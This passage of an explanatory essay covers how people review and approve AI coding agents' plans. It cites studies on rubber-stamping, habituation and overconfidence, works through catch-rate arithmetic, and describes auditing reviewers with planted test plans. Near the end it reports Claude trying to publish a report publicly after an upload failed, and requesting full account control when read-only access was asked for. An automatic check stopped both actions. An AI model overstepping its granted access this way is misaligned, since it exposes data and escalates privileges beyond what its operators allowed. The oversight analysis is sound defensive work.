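- Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who reported none (43%).
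- In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time.
- In the small study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

Suppose 2% of the agent's plans would do harm. A judge who catches 13.6% of the harmful plans and rejects no good ones lowers the risk that an approved plan does harm to about 1.7%. If a plan is worth running only when that risk is below 1%, the company would be better off running none of the plans. The judge would have to catch just over half of the harmful plans to make her approval worth acting on.

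An inattentive check can also reassure people without good reason. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents and were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. They ran tests and inspected results, but not in a way that would have revealed the hidden defects. A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's steps, which increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

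In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved, which could also explain the rise in approval.

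Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may be partly because a plan requires one decision instead of dozens. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes technical limits on where the company's coding agent can write and whether it can use the internet. The agent needs approval only to go beyond those limits. If too many routine actions still need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the limits first. OpenAI and Anthropic now also have software review many of the remaining requests. For high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the database move, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's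 actions themselves.

Letting users write standing rules in advance is a less certain remedy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its tasks. They found that participants' own rules blocked fewer of these seven actions than case-by-case approval or an automatic review did. For most kinds of action, participants had set the rule to "ask", and they later approved most of the excessive actions.

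### Auditing the judges

To learn how well its judges perform, a company needs a record of each plan, the judge's decision and reasons, and what happened afterwards. The approval rate alone isn't enough. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

The quickest test is to mix in plans with known flaws, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The company should tell judges that some plans are tests, without revealing which, and make sure test plans can never run. It should also include some plans known to be good, to measure false alarms.

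A few tests are weak evidence that a judge reliably catches flawed plans. A judge who misses one flawed plan in ten would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The tests also cover only flaws that somebody at the company has thought of.

The company can find other flaws by comparing approvals with later results. This is slow when harm is rare, but delays and failed steps are more common and can show earlier that a judge is too optimistic.

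Rejected plans are never carried out, so the company won't notice when a judge is too strict, as it would if she were too lenient. To catch this, a second judge should review a sample of the rejected plans, or the company can try some of them on a copy of the database.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing them their approval rates alongside later defects, and checking long runs of approvals. A long run doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of plans deserve approval, a perfect judge will still approve 100 in a row about 5% of the time.

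Near misses provide evidence before anything goes badly wrong. Anthropic describes a case where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. An automatic check stopped both actions, but a company can keep similar records of what its judges stop or fail to stop.

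Each record should include how bad the harm could have been. In a separate analysis, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 was a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. The record should also include what the judge could see. If she approved the database move and a colleague noticed the missing access rules an hour later, she may have overlooked them, or the form may not have mentioned them.
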